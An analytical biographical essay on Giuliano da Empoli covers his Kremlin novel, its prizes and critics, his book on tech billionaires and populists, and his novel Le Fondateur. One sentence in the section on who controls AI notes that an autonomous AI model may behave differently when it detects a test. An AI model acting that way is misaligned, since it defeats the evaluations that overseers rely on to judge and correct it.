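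The people around the Tsar are hardly free themselves. In one scene, bankers, ministers and generals of the security service fill a shabby theatre to see a play by Brandeis that ridicules people like them, and they applaud wildly out of prudence. Baranov calls the privilege of being close to power a form of slavery. Da Empoli told Nasha Gazeta that Baranov speaks for everyone who underestimated Putin and realised too late that he followed the rules of a school playground, where bullies earn respect by kneeing people. Baranov supplies the Tsar with ideas for years before he sees that the Tsar relies on violence.

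Rulers depend on other people even to carry out violence. Baranov says every tsar's nightmare is that soldiers will refuse to fire on the crowd, and towards the end of the novel he imagines machines that would never refuse. This is why Zamyatin belongs in the novel, whose narrator reads *We* as a warning about Silicon Valley and the Chinese Communist Party as much as about Stalin.

### Publication in wartime, sales and prizes

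Da Empoli gave Gallimard the manuscript in January 2021. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the novel came out that April. According to Gastineau, Gallimard first printed only a few thousand copies, and the literary agent François Samuelson later joked that Putin had been the book's "XXL" press officer.

Once the war began, readers turned to the novel to understand how Putin's circle thinks and what Putin would do next, and some booksellers displayed it with current affairs as well as fiction. Hubert Védrine, a former foreign minister, found it "incredibly credible", and Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, enjoyed it. Da Empoli went on television and radio to analyse the fighting. He told the New York Times that he had not expected this. He also said that he might not have been able to write the book, or have wanted to, after the war had begun.

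On 27 October 2022 the Académie française gave the novel its Grand Prix du roman, worth €10,000 according to Swissinfo's *Swiss-Italian author wins top French literary prize*. It received nine of the seventeen votes, the smallest possible majority. Hélène Carrère d'Encausse, the historian of Russia who headed the Académie, had told da Empoli that summer that he would win. According to Gastineau, she said so outside a restaurant where her son, the writer Emmanuel Carrère, had just been discussing a film of the book. She could not have kept the promise without the votes of eight other members, but the conversation suggests some familiarity between the jury and the author.

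The Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, followed on 3 November. Da Empoli was the favourite, and DW's *Top French literary Goncourt Prize goes to Brigitte Giraud* reports that eight of the twelve literary journalists polled by the trade magazine *Livres Hebdo* expected him to win. The jury split five to five between his novel and Brigitte Giraud's *Vivre vite*, about the death of her partner in a motorcycle accident. After fourteen rounds of voting, the maximum according to The New World's *The literary prize for friction*, the jury's president, Didier Decoin, cast the deciding vote for Giraud. Modern Ghana's *Story of personal tragedy* quotes Decoin praising the "simplicity and authenticity" with which she wrote about destiny.

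The novel had sold nearly 100,000 copies by then, more than 430,000 by January 2023, and 930,000 by September 2026, according to Gastineau. These figures may not count the same thing, but if they are roughly comparable, most of the first year's sales came after the two prizes, when the war was already eight months old. The invasion made people talk about the book, but the prizes and Christmas probably led to more sales.

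### The objections of Russia specialists

Cécile Vaissié, a political scientist at Rennes 2 University who specialises in Russia, thought the novel conveyed "the clichés of Russian propaganda, with a few small nuances". She called it a kind of Russia Today (the Kremlin's television channel) for Saint-Germain-des-Prés, the literary quarter of Paris. Other specialists complained that the novel portrays Putin as a leader who fights the oligarchs for the people and restores a country that the West has despised. Alexandre Melnik, a former Russian diplomat who opposes Putin, feared that French leaders were using the book as a textbook.

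Antoine Nicolle, a researcher in Russian studies, objected in *Le Monde* that the novel's picture of Russia was exotic and stereotyped, and that only a well-informed reader could separate fact from invention. A reviewer in *The Spectator* listed mistakes such a reader would notice, including nicknames that no Russian uses and Moscow workers who could not afford to heat their homes in the 1990s, when the city's heating was almost free. The reviewer also did not believe that the grandfather's library could have survived the Soviet Union intact.

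Da Empoli replied that "the challenge of the book is to take the devil's point of view", and that he saw it more as political fiction than as a guide to Russia. Sylvie Bermann, a former French ambassador in Moscow, defended it on similar grounds, arguing that the French had to hear how the Kremlin talked and that they could do so without agreeing.

This is a good answer to Vaissié, since a novelist who lets a villain speak persuasively has not endorsed him, but it would be stronger if someone in the book argued back. As Liberties complains, the narrator never seriously questions Baranov, and nobody challenges his generalisations about Russians and the decadent West. Nicolle's point is harder to answer. Da Empoli told a group of school students that all the facts in the book were real apart from Baranov's private life, and he accepted the invitations to explain the war that the novel brought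 him. He had researched it by visiting Russia four times and reading a great deal, and he never met Surkov. That is ample research for political fiction, but a reader looking for a guide to the Kremlin should know that it was all he did.

There is less evidence for Melnik's fear about policy. He pointed to remarks by President Emmanuel Macron that seemed sympathetic to Russian grievances, such as calls not to humiliate Russia. But Macron had been arguing for better relations with Moscow since 2019, well before the novel existed. When the New York Times asked three of his advisers whether he had read it, they did not know or would not say.

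The American Conservative oversimplified when it divided French intellectuals into Russophiles who loved the book and Russophobes who hated it, since Melnik is Russian and objected to Putin. The division does fit Carrère d'Encausse, who called the novel "a key to understanding Putin". She had long held Putin in some esteem and admitted her mistake after the invasion. When she died in 2023, Putin praised her as a great friend of Russia.

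### The film and da Empoli's place in French public life

Da Empoli admired Olivier Assayas's *Carlos*, a portrayal of the terrorist Carlos, and had posted his manuscript to the director. Assayas was not convinced at first, but he changed his mind after the book's success and wrote the script with Emmanuel Carrère, who had written a book about the Russian writer and agitator Eduard Limonov. The film, with Paul Dano as Baranov and Jude Law as Putin, competed at the Venice festival in 2025 and opened in French cinemas in January 2026.

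By then da Empoli and Macron were on first-name terms. According to Liberties, da Empoli sometimes lunched with the president, who also took him to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2024. A July 2023 decree made him a knight of the Legion of Honour, France's highest order of merit. Macron presented the insignia in November 2025 and told him he was not "the wizard of the Kremlin" but, for that evening, "the sage of the Élysée". The philosopher Bernard-Henri Lévy, who says he agrees with da Empoli on most major subjects, brought him onto the supervisory board of Arte France, the French half of the Franco-German cultural broadcaster.

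This closeness to power has itself drawn criticism. On 28 January 2026 da Empoli led a discussion at Sciences Po with the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland, Mette Frederiksen and Jens-Frederik Nielsen, who were touring Europe because Donald Trump wanted to acquire Greenland. Frederiksen said that Europe had to rearm "now, not by 2035" (Vezzoli 2026, *Frederiksen in Paris*). Liberties called da Empoli an "intellectual-for-hire" because he did not challenge her. The phrase implies that he was paid, but the essay gives no evidence of this, and a chairman may reasonably leave the argument to his guests. Still, it was a student, not da Empoli, who asked Frederiksen how buying American F-35 fighter jets would make Europe less dependent on the United States.

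## Writing on technology companies and AI, 2025–2026

Da Empoli already had a second bestseller when he chaired that discussion in January 2026. Gallimard had published *L'Heure des prédateurs*, translated as *The Hour of the Predator*, in 2025. According to Liberties, it sold 200,000 copies in France in two months, and French sales had reached 366,000 by September 2026.

Da Empoli's essay is only 151 pages long in its French edition, and much of it consists of scenes from his travels among the powerful. He said in The Irish Times' *Giuliano da Empoli on ‘predatory’ big tech and Trump* (2025) that "reality is a disloyal competitor to fiction" because events, unlike novels, do not have to make sense. So he chose to "treat reality as if it was fiction" and build the book from scenes and characters.

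### Montezuma and the Borgians

Da Empoli begins the book in 1519, when news of Hernán Cortés reaches the Aztec emperor Montezuma II. Some advisers want to crush the small band of Spaniards, while others warn that the strangers have supernatural powers. Montezuma sends them gifts and orders them not to advance. David Patrikarakos (2025), who reviewed the book for the British magazine *UnHerd*, explains that Montezuma stands for today's political establishment and the conquistadors for the leaders and technology billionaires who are replacing it. Da Empoli writes as an Aztec scribe recording the defeat of his own side.

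Montezuma's hesitation only partly explains Cortés's victory. Cortés also had the help of many thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and of a smallpox epidemic. The allies make the comparison more apt, since modern conquerors also need people who resent the old rulers.

Da Empoli calls the conquerors "Borgians", after Cesare Borgia, a pope's son who carved out a state in central Italy around 1500. Machiavelli met Borgia as an envoy of Florence and later wrote about him in *The Prince*. A Borgian acts as if there were no limits and bypasses laws and officials when they do not produce the result he wants. Kremlin insiders call this "manual override".

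El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, is one of da Empoli's main examples. In da Empoli's phrase, Bukele replaced the penal code with a tattoo manual. Soldiers arrested some 80,000 people for wearing gang symbols, including some who had merely chosen the wrong tattoo, and Bukele published pictures of the prisoners on their knees. The murder rate fell tenfold. Da Empoli calls this kind of act a political miracle because, like a miracle, it suspends the ordinary rules.

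Da Empoli argues that this works because voters feel that nothing ever changes. A sudden, rash decision impresses them because only someone with real power would dare to take it, whereas "any bureaucrat" could take a careful one. Opponents then object, correctly, that the leader has broken the law. Da Empoli calls this "politically a weak answer" because it defends the rules that voters blame for the paralysis. He told The Irish Times that almost every Democrat who had run for president or vice-president since the early 1980s was a lawyer. That is right for the party's nominees, all of whom had law degrees except Al Gore and Tim Walz, but JD Vance, Donald Trump's vice-president, also has one.

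Bukele's miracle was also more gradual than it sounds. El Salvador's murder rate had already fallen from about 103 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 18 in 2021. The mass arrests began in March 2022, so they can explain only the last part of the fall, to about 2.

Legal procedure also sometimes defeats leaders who act fast. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law one night in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours, and the constitutional court removed him the following April. Da Empoli counts Jair Bolsonaro among the predators, but in September 2025 Brazil's supreme court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. Da Empoli's argument is better at explaining why rule-breaking appeals to voters than at predicting who will win.

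### What billionaires and autocrats have in common

Da Empoli gave his fullest account of the alliance between the politicians and the technology billionaires to Esther Vera of the Catalan newspaper *Ara* in October 2025. He thinks the politicians are an ancient type that readers of Suetonius or Tacitus would recognise, who believe in strength, hierarchy and often the nation. In his view, the billionaires believe in none of these and are, in his word, "posthuman". But he thinks both groups want to remove the old political and media elites, and any rules or institutions that could restrain them. He says revolutionaries don't need to agree about the future as long as they agree on whom to overthrow.

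Technology companies and aggressive politicians also help each other in practical ways. Social media helps these politicians win, for the reasons da Empoli had given in *The Engineers of Chaos*. Once in office, they can protect the companies from regulation.

In his *Financial Times* essay *How Tech Lords and Populists Changed the Rules of Power* (2025), da Empoli distinguished technology billionaires from an older global elite. ArnoldIT's *Forget AI. The Real Game Is Control by Tech Wizards* (2025) quotes him as writing that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman "have nothing in common with the technocrats of Davos", who believed in competent management.

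Patrikarakos compares the book with *The Technological Republic* (2025) by Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to armies, police forces and companies. Karp wants Silicon Valley's engineers to work for the American state and revive its national culture. He admires leaders who behave like owners and distrusts committees, so he closely fits the description of a Borgian. But he is a nationalist, and da Empoli told *Ara* that the technology predators were not nationalists. The alliance may therefore rest on more shared belief than da Empoli allows. It can also break down quickly, as Musk and Trump showed when they quarrelled in public in June 2025, days after Musk left the government.

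Da Empoli blames the older politicians for letting the companies grow so strong. As an adviser he often watched what he calls "rituals of degradation", in which a head of government begs a technology billionaire for a research centre or at least a data centre. In his account, the billionaire regards the politician as an endangered species, and the politician usually gets only a selfie and a moment of looking modern. This is a little unfair, since Microsoft promised France €4 billion of investment in May 2024 after similar courting, though investment does not give a government any control over the company.

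One of da Empoli's examples of political surrender is partly wrong. Eric Schmidt of Google helped with the data operation for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, and da Empoli writes that the antitrust authorities had started legal action against Google but closed the case two weeks after the election. But the Federal Trade Commission closed its investigation of Google's search business on 3 January 2013, eight weeks after the election, and had never sued over it. The timing may still look suspicious, but it does not prove a favour. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, under Trump, and won in 2024.

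### Riyadh and Lisbon

The Ritz-Carlton in Riyadh closed to ordinary guests for three months from 4 November 2017, while Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, detained roughly 300 of the kingdom's most powerful men there. His interrogators tortured some of them. Da Empoli writes that guards stripped the prisoners on arrival and assembled them in plain white tops and trousers, like newborn babies. He compares the purge with Senigallia, where on the last day of 1502 Cesare Borgia invited rebellious captains to a reconciliation, seized them and had two strangled that night.

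Bin Salman and Borgia both used hospitality as a trap, but bin Salman's position was much more secure. He was already heir to the throne and had the backing of his father's state. Borgia depended on his own father, Pope Alexander VI, and lost almost everything soon after the pope died in August 1503.

Liberties complains that da Empoli never explains what he was doing at the hotel. He opens the chapter as though he is about to meet the prince, but describes no meeting. The complaint is fair, because readers need to know who invited a witness and what he saw. His visit gave him a setting, but newspapers had reported the detentions years earlier.

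In May 2023, da Empoli appeared on stage in Lisbon with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at the Bilderberg meeting, a private annual conference of politicians and business leaders. Henry Kissinger was in the audience. In da Empoli's account, the two men promised that AI would solve humanity's problems but did not understand what would happen. He thought they were "replacing knowledge with faith" and returning people to "a world of incomprehensible magic".

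No public transcript of the discussion exists, so readers have to trust da Empoli's summary. Altman and Hassabis sounded more worried in public that month. On 16 May, Altman asked American senators to require licences for powerful AI models, and on 30 May both men signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They may have been more cheerful in private, and they kept building the technology. But da Empoli leaves out the fears they expressed in public, which would have complicated his picture of them as believers.

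### Who controls AI

Da Empoli argues that AI increases the political power of technology companies. People now conduct much of their public and private life through screens, he told *Ara*, and so have moved into a territory where these companies are sovereign and there are "no rules". AI belongs to private companies that have, he writes, "elevated themselves to the ranks of nation states". The claim about rules is too strong, at least for Europe, where the EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022 and the AI Act in 2024. He is more convincing when he argues that governments acted late, and that regulation became harder once the companies had allies in the White House.

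Da Empoli also describes AI itself as a power that nobody fully understands but everyone will have to live under, and he expects people to pray to it as their ancestors prayed to the gods. He thinks it resembles the Borgians because only the result counts, not the procedure. He quotes the French theologian François Fénelon's warning that nobody can expect a superior power to stay moderate.

A large AI model is not necessarily beyond control just because engineers cannot fully explain how it reaches its answers. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they learned its dangers by observing patients. A model that can plan and act on its own is harder to judge this way than a drug, because it may behave differently when it detects a test. Da Empoli relies more on religious images than on this kind of argument.

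The two sets of claims would call for different remedies. If the companies control AI, governments can control it by controlling the companies. If nobody can control it, making the companies answer to voters would not be enough, and governments might have to stop them from building it. In interviews da Empoli leans towards the first view. He told *Ara* that printing had different effects in imperial China, Reformation Europe and the Muslim caliphates, and that societies could likewise choose how to use AI.

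That choice is central to his view of democracy. He says the great political division of the twentieth century was over which decisions to leave to the state and which to the market, and that the new one is over which to leave to humans and which to algorithms. This framing is useful and does not depend on how powerful AI will become. For example, a welfare office that starts using software to decide whom to investigate for fraud has moved that decision from people to a machine, probably without asking voters.

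Da Empoli is less clear about what he wants governments to do. He would like a coalition of democracies, including countries such as Canada and Brazil, to adopt AI in a way that protects elections and public debate. He praises Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, for openly opposing the big technology companies. He also says Trump creates a "hypnosis" by doing something startling every day, and he wants journalists to break it. But he doesn't say which decisions humans should keep, what laws the coalition should pass or how it could enforce them against American companies that have their government's support. He told *Ara* that "there are technical solutions" without naming one. *The Irish Times* found the book "light on solutions", and da Empoli answers that he wanted to paint a very dark picture to provoke a reaction.

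His historical reason for hope is also weaker than he suggests. He says that early in the sixteenth century new artillery could break any city's walls, until engineers designed better walls and Italy enjoyed relative peace. But Italy was peaceful after 1559 largely because Spain had won the wars and dominated the peninsula, which makes it a discouraging example for someone who wants Europe to keep its independence.

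### *Le Fondateur*

In 2025 da Empoli also edited *L'Empire de l'ombre*, a collection of texts about war and territory in the age of AI. La Vie des idées (2026) mentions it alongside the work of *Le Grand Continent*, a journal that translates and analyses the "neoreactionaries". These writers, who are influential among some technology investors, want to replace democracy with a state run like a company. Their ideas resemble those of the central character in da Empoli's second novel.

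Gallimard published *Le Fondateur* ("The Founder") in October 2026. *Après “Le Mage du Kremlin”, quand sortira le nouveau roman* (Lepense, 2026) had given 15 October as the release date, though the bookseller Fnac's magazine carried a review on 1 October. The book follows G., a political adviser who has fallen from power and goes to work for Alexandre Zimmer, one of the world's most powerful and secretive technology entrepreneurs. Zimmer's company, Panoptik, is based in Marbella, Spain, and sells data analysis, which in practice means AI-assisted surveillance. G. discovers that the rules of power he learned in politics no longer apply. Zimmer wants to run the world like a business, let the strong dominate the weak and free innovation from democratic constraints.

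Da Empoli has said that he based the story on Peter Thiel and Palantir, which Thiel co-founded. Palantir is named after the seeing stones in *The Lord of the Rings*, and Panoptik after the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing when. The match is not exact, since Karp, not Thiel, runs Palantir from day to day, and Zimmer's unspoken love for a woman has no obvious source in the life of Thiel, who is married to a man. In *The Wizard of the Kremlin*, da Empoli had similarly based a character on Vladislav Surkov but changed some details.

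The novel is mainly about what men like Zimmer want to do to everyone else. Tonkin quotes a line in which a "handful of men" now "tinker with human experience as if they were slowly adjusting a dimmer". A dimmer changes the light for everyone in the room, and they may not notice if the change is slow.

Da Empoli explained the idea in an interview with La Presse Canadienne in Montreal on 26 November 2026, before the city's book fair. In Glorieux (2026), *L'auteur européen Giuliano da Empoli explore la quête de pouvoir*, he says that technology entrepreneurs like to call themselves founders, a word that recalls America's Founding Fathers, because they want to found "a new human condition" and set its rules. They see human choices, mistakes and weaknesses as obstacles, and want to replace them with algorithms. Zimmer has such weaknesses too. He can design instruments that will govern the world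 but cannot speak to the woman he loves. Da Empoli wanted readers to feel less intimidated, and said, "We are not facing gods, we are facing men."

He also said that Palantir's power now reaches "the very heart of the sovereignty of states", because governments use its software for military operations, border control and intelligence. Palantir usually replies that its customers keep control of their own data. That addresses fears of spying better than it addresses da Empoli's worry that a government may no longer be able to do its work without the company. He could have cited France, whose domestic intelligence service turned to Palantir after the Paris attacks of 2015 and kept using its software under Emmanuel Macron.

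French reviewers disagreed about whether this material makes a good novel. Léonard Desbrières (2026), in *Avis “Le Fondateur”*, a review in Fnac's magazine, admired the book as both a well-researched document and a gripping story. He noted that da Empoli's essays serve as preparation for his novels, with *The Hour of the Predator* leading to this one. He also found the books frightening because the stories in them "are true". This blurs fact and invention in the way that had troubled Russia specialists about the first novel. Fnac was selling the book through links in the review.

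Olivia Phélip, in Atlantico's *« Le Fondateur » de Giuliano da Empoli* (2026), read the novel as a dark and urgent warning about a nearly Faustian pact between technology and politics. Catherine Santeff, in the conservative magazine *Causeur*, asked whether anyone can make a novel out of post-humans. Fiction usually depends on people who hesitate, make mistakes and want things they cannot have, traits Zimmer hopes to abolish. Da Empoli sensibly has Zimmer fail to rid himself of them, though the lonely genius who can't talk to women is familiar from other stories about Silicon Valley.

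### The argument over da Empoli

Specialists in foreign affairs took *The Hour of the Predator* seriously as a book about world order. G. John Ikenberry (2026), a Princeton scholar who has long defended the liberal international order, stressed in his *Foreign Affairs* review that the new elite threatens a Western-led system based on diplomacy, international law and democratic norms, and that authoritarian rule and AI are converging. In *How autocrats and tech billionaires are disintegrating history*, a reviewer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, liked da Empoli's ability to be both an insider and an outsider, and thought the threat was so new that it had paralysed the old guard. Da Empoli considers only half of the threat new, because he sees the politicians as a very old type that new technology has brought back.

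Liberties distrusts the access that the Lowy reviewer admired. It points out that da Empoli describes the United Nations meeting in the book without telling readers that he was there as Macron's guest. It also objects that Europe's leaders hardly appear among the culprits, so Europeans can enjoy reading about American and Arab villains without asking why their own governments have done so badly. This criticism is persuasive, because da Empoli blames the old elites for submitting to the technology companies and knows many of Europe's leaders personally. He was blunter in Montreal, where he called Europe's response to the "alliance of predators" humiliating and praised Canada's leaders by comparison.

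Tonkin's essay appeared in *UnHerd* four days after that interview, under a headline that calls da Empoli "centrism's false prophet" and adds that his foes are "in rapid retreat". Tonkin places da Empoli among anxious moderates who have found that warnings of a technological and authoritarian apocalypse sell well. He also thinks da Empoli is "enthralled" by the people he condemns and passes that fascination on to his readers.

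Da Empoli had already answered the charge of fascination. He told *Ara* that it is useless to call an opponent stupid, crazy and evil after losing to him, and that he tries to understand how such people think. That is a good defence of his method, but he may still misread them. He reckons, in a remark Tonkin repeats, that his days in government were about 70 per cent *Veep*, a television comedy about incompetent politicians. Yet he treats the predators' rashness as strategy, when some of it may be the same incompetence.

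Tonkin's charge of false prophecy is harder to judge, because da Empoli's forecast is so broad. He told *Ara* that there would be no "return to normal" and that Trump's election had opened a new era. A few lost elections would not refute that, since the social media companies would still reward anger and other politicians could benefit from it. He also told *The Irish Times* that what happens next is always "what is unpredictable", so he could explain a predator's defeat as easily as a victory.
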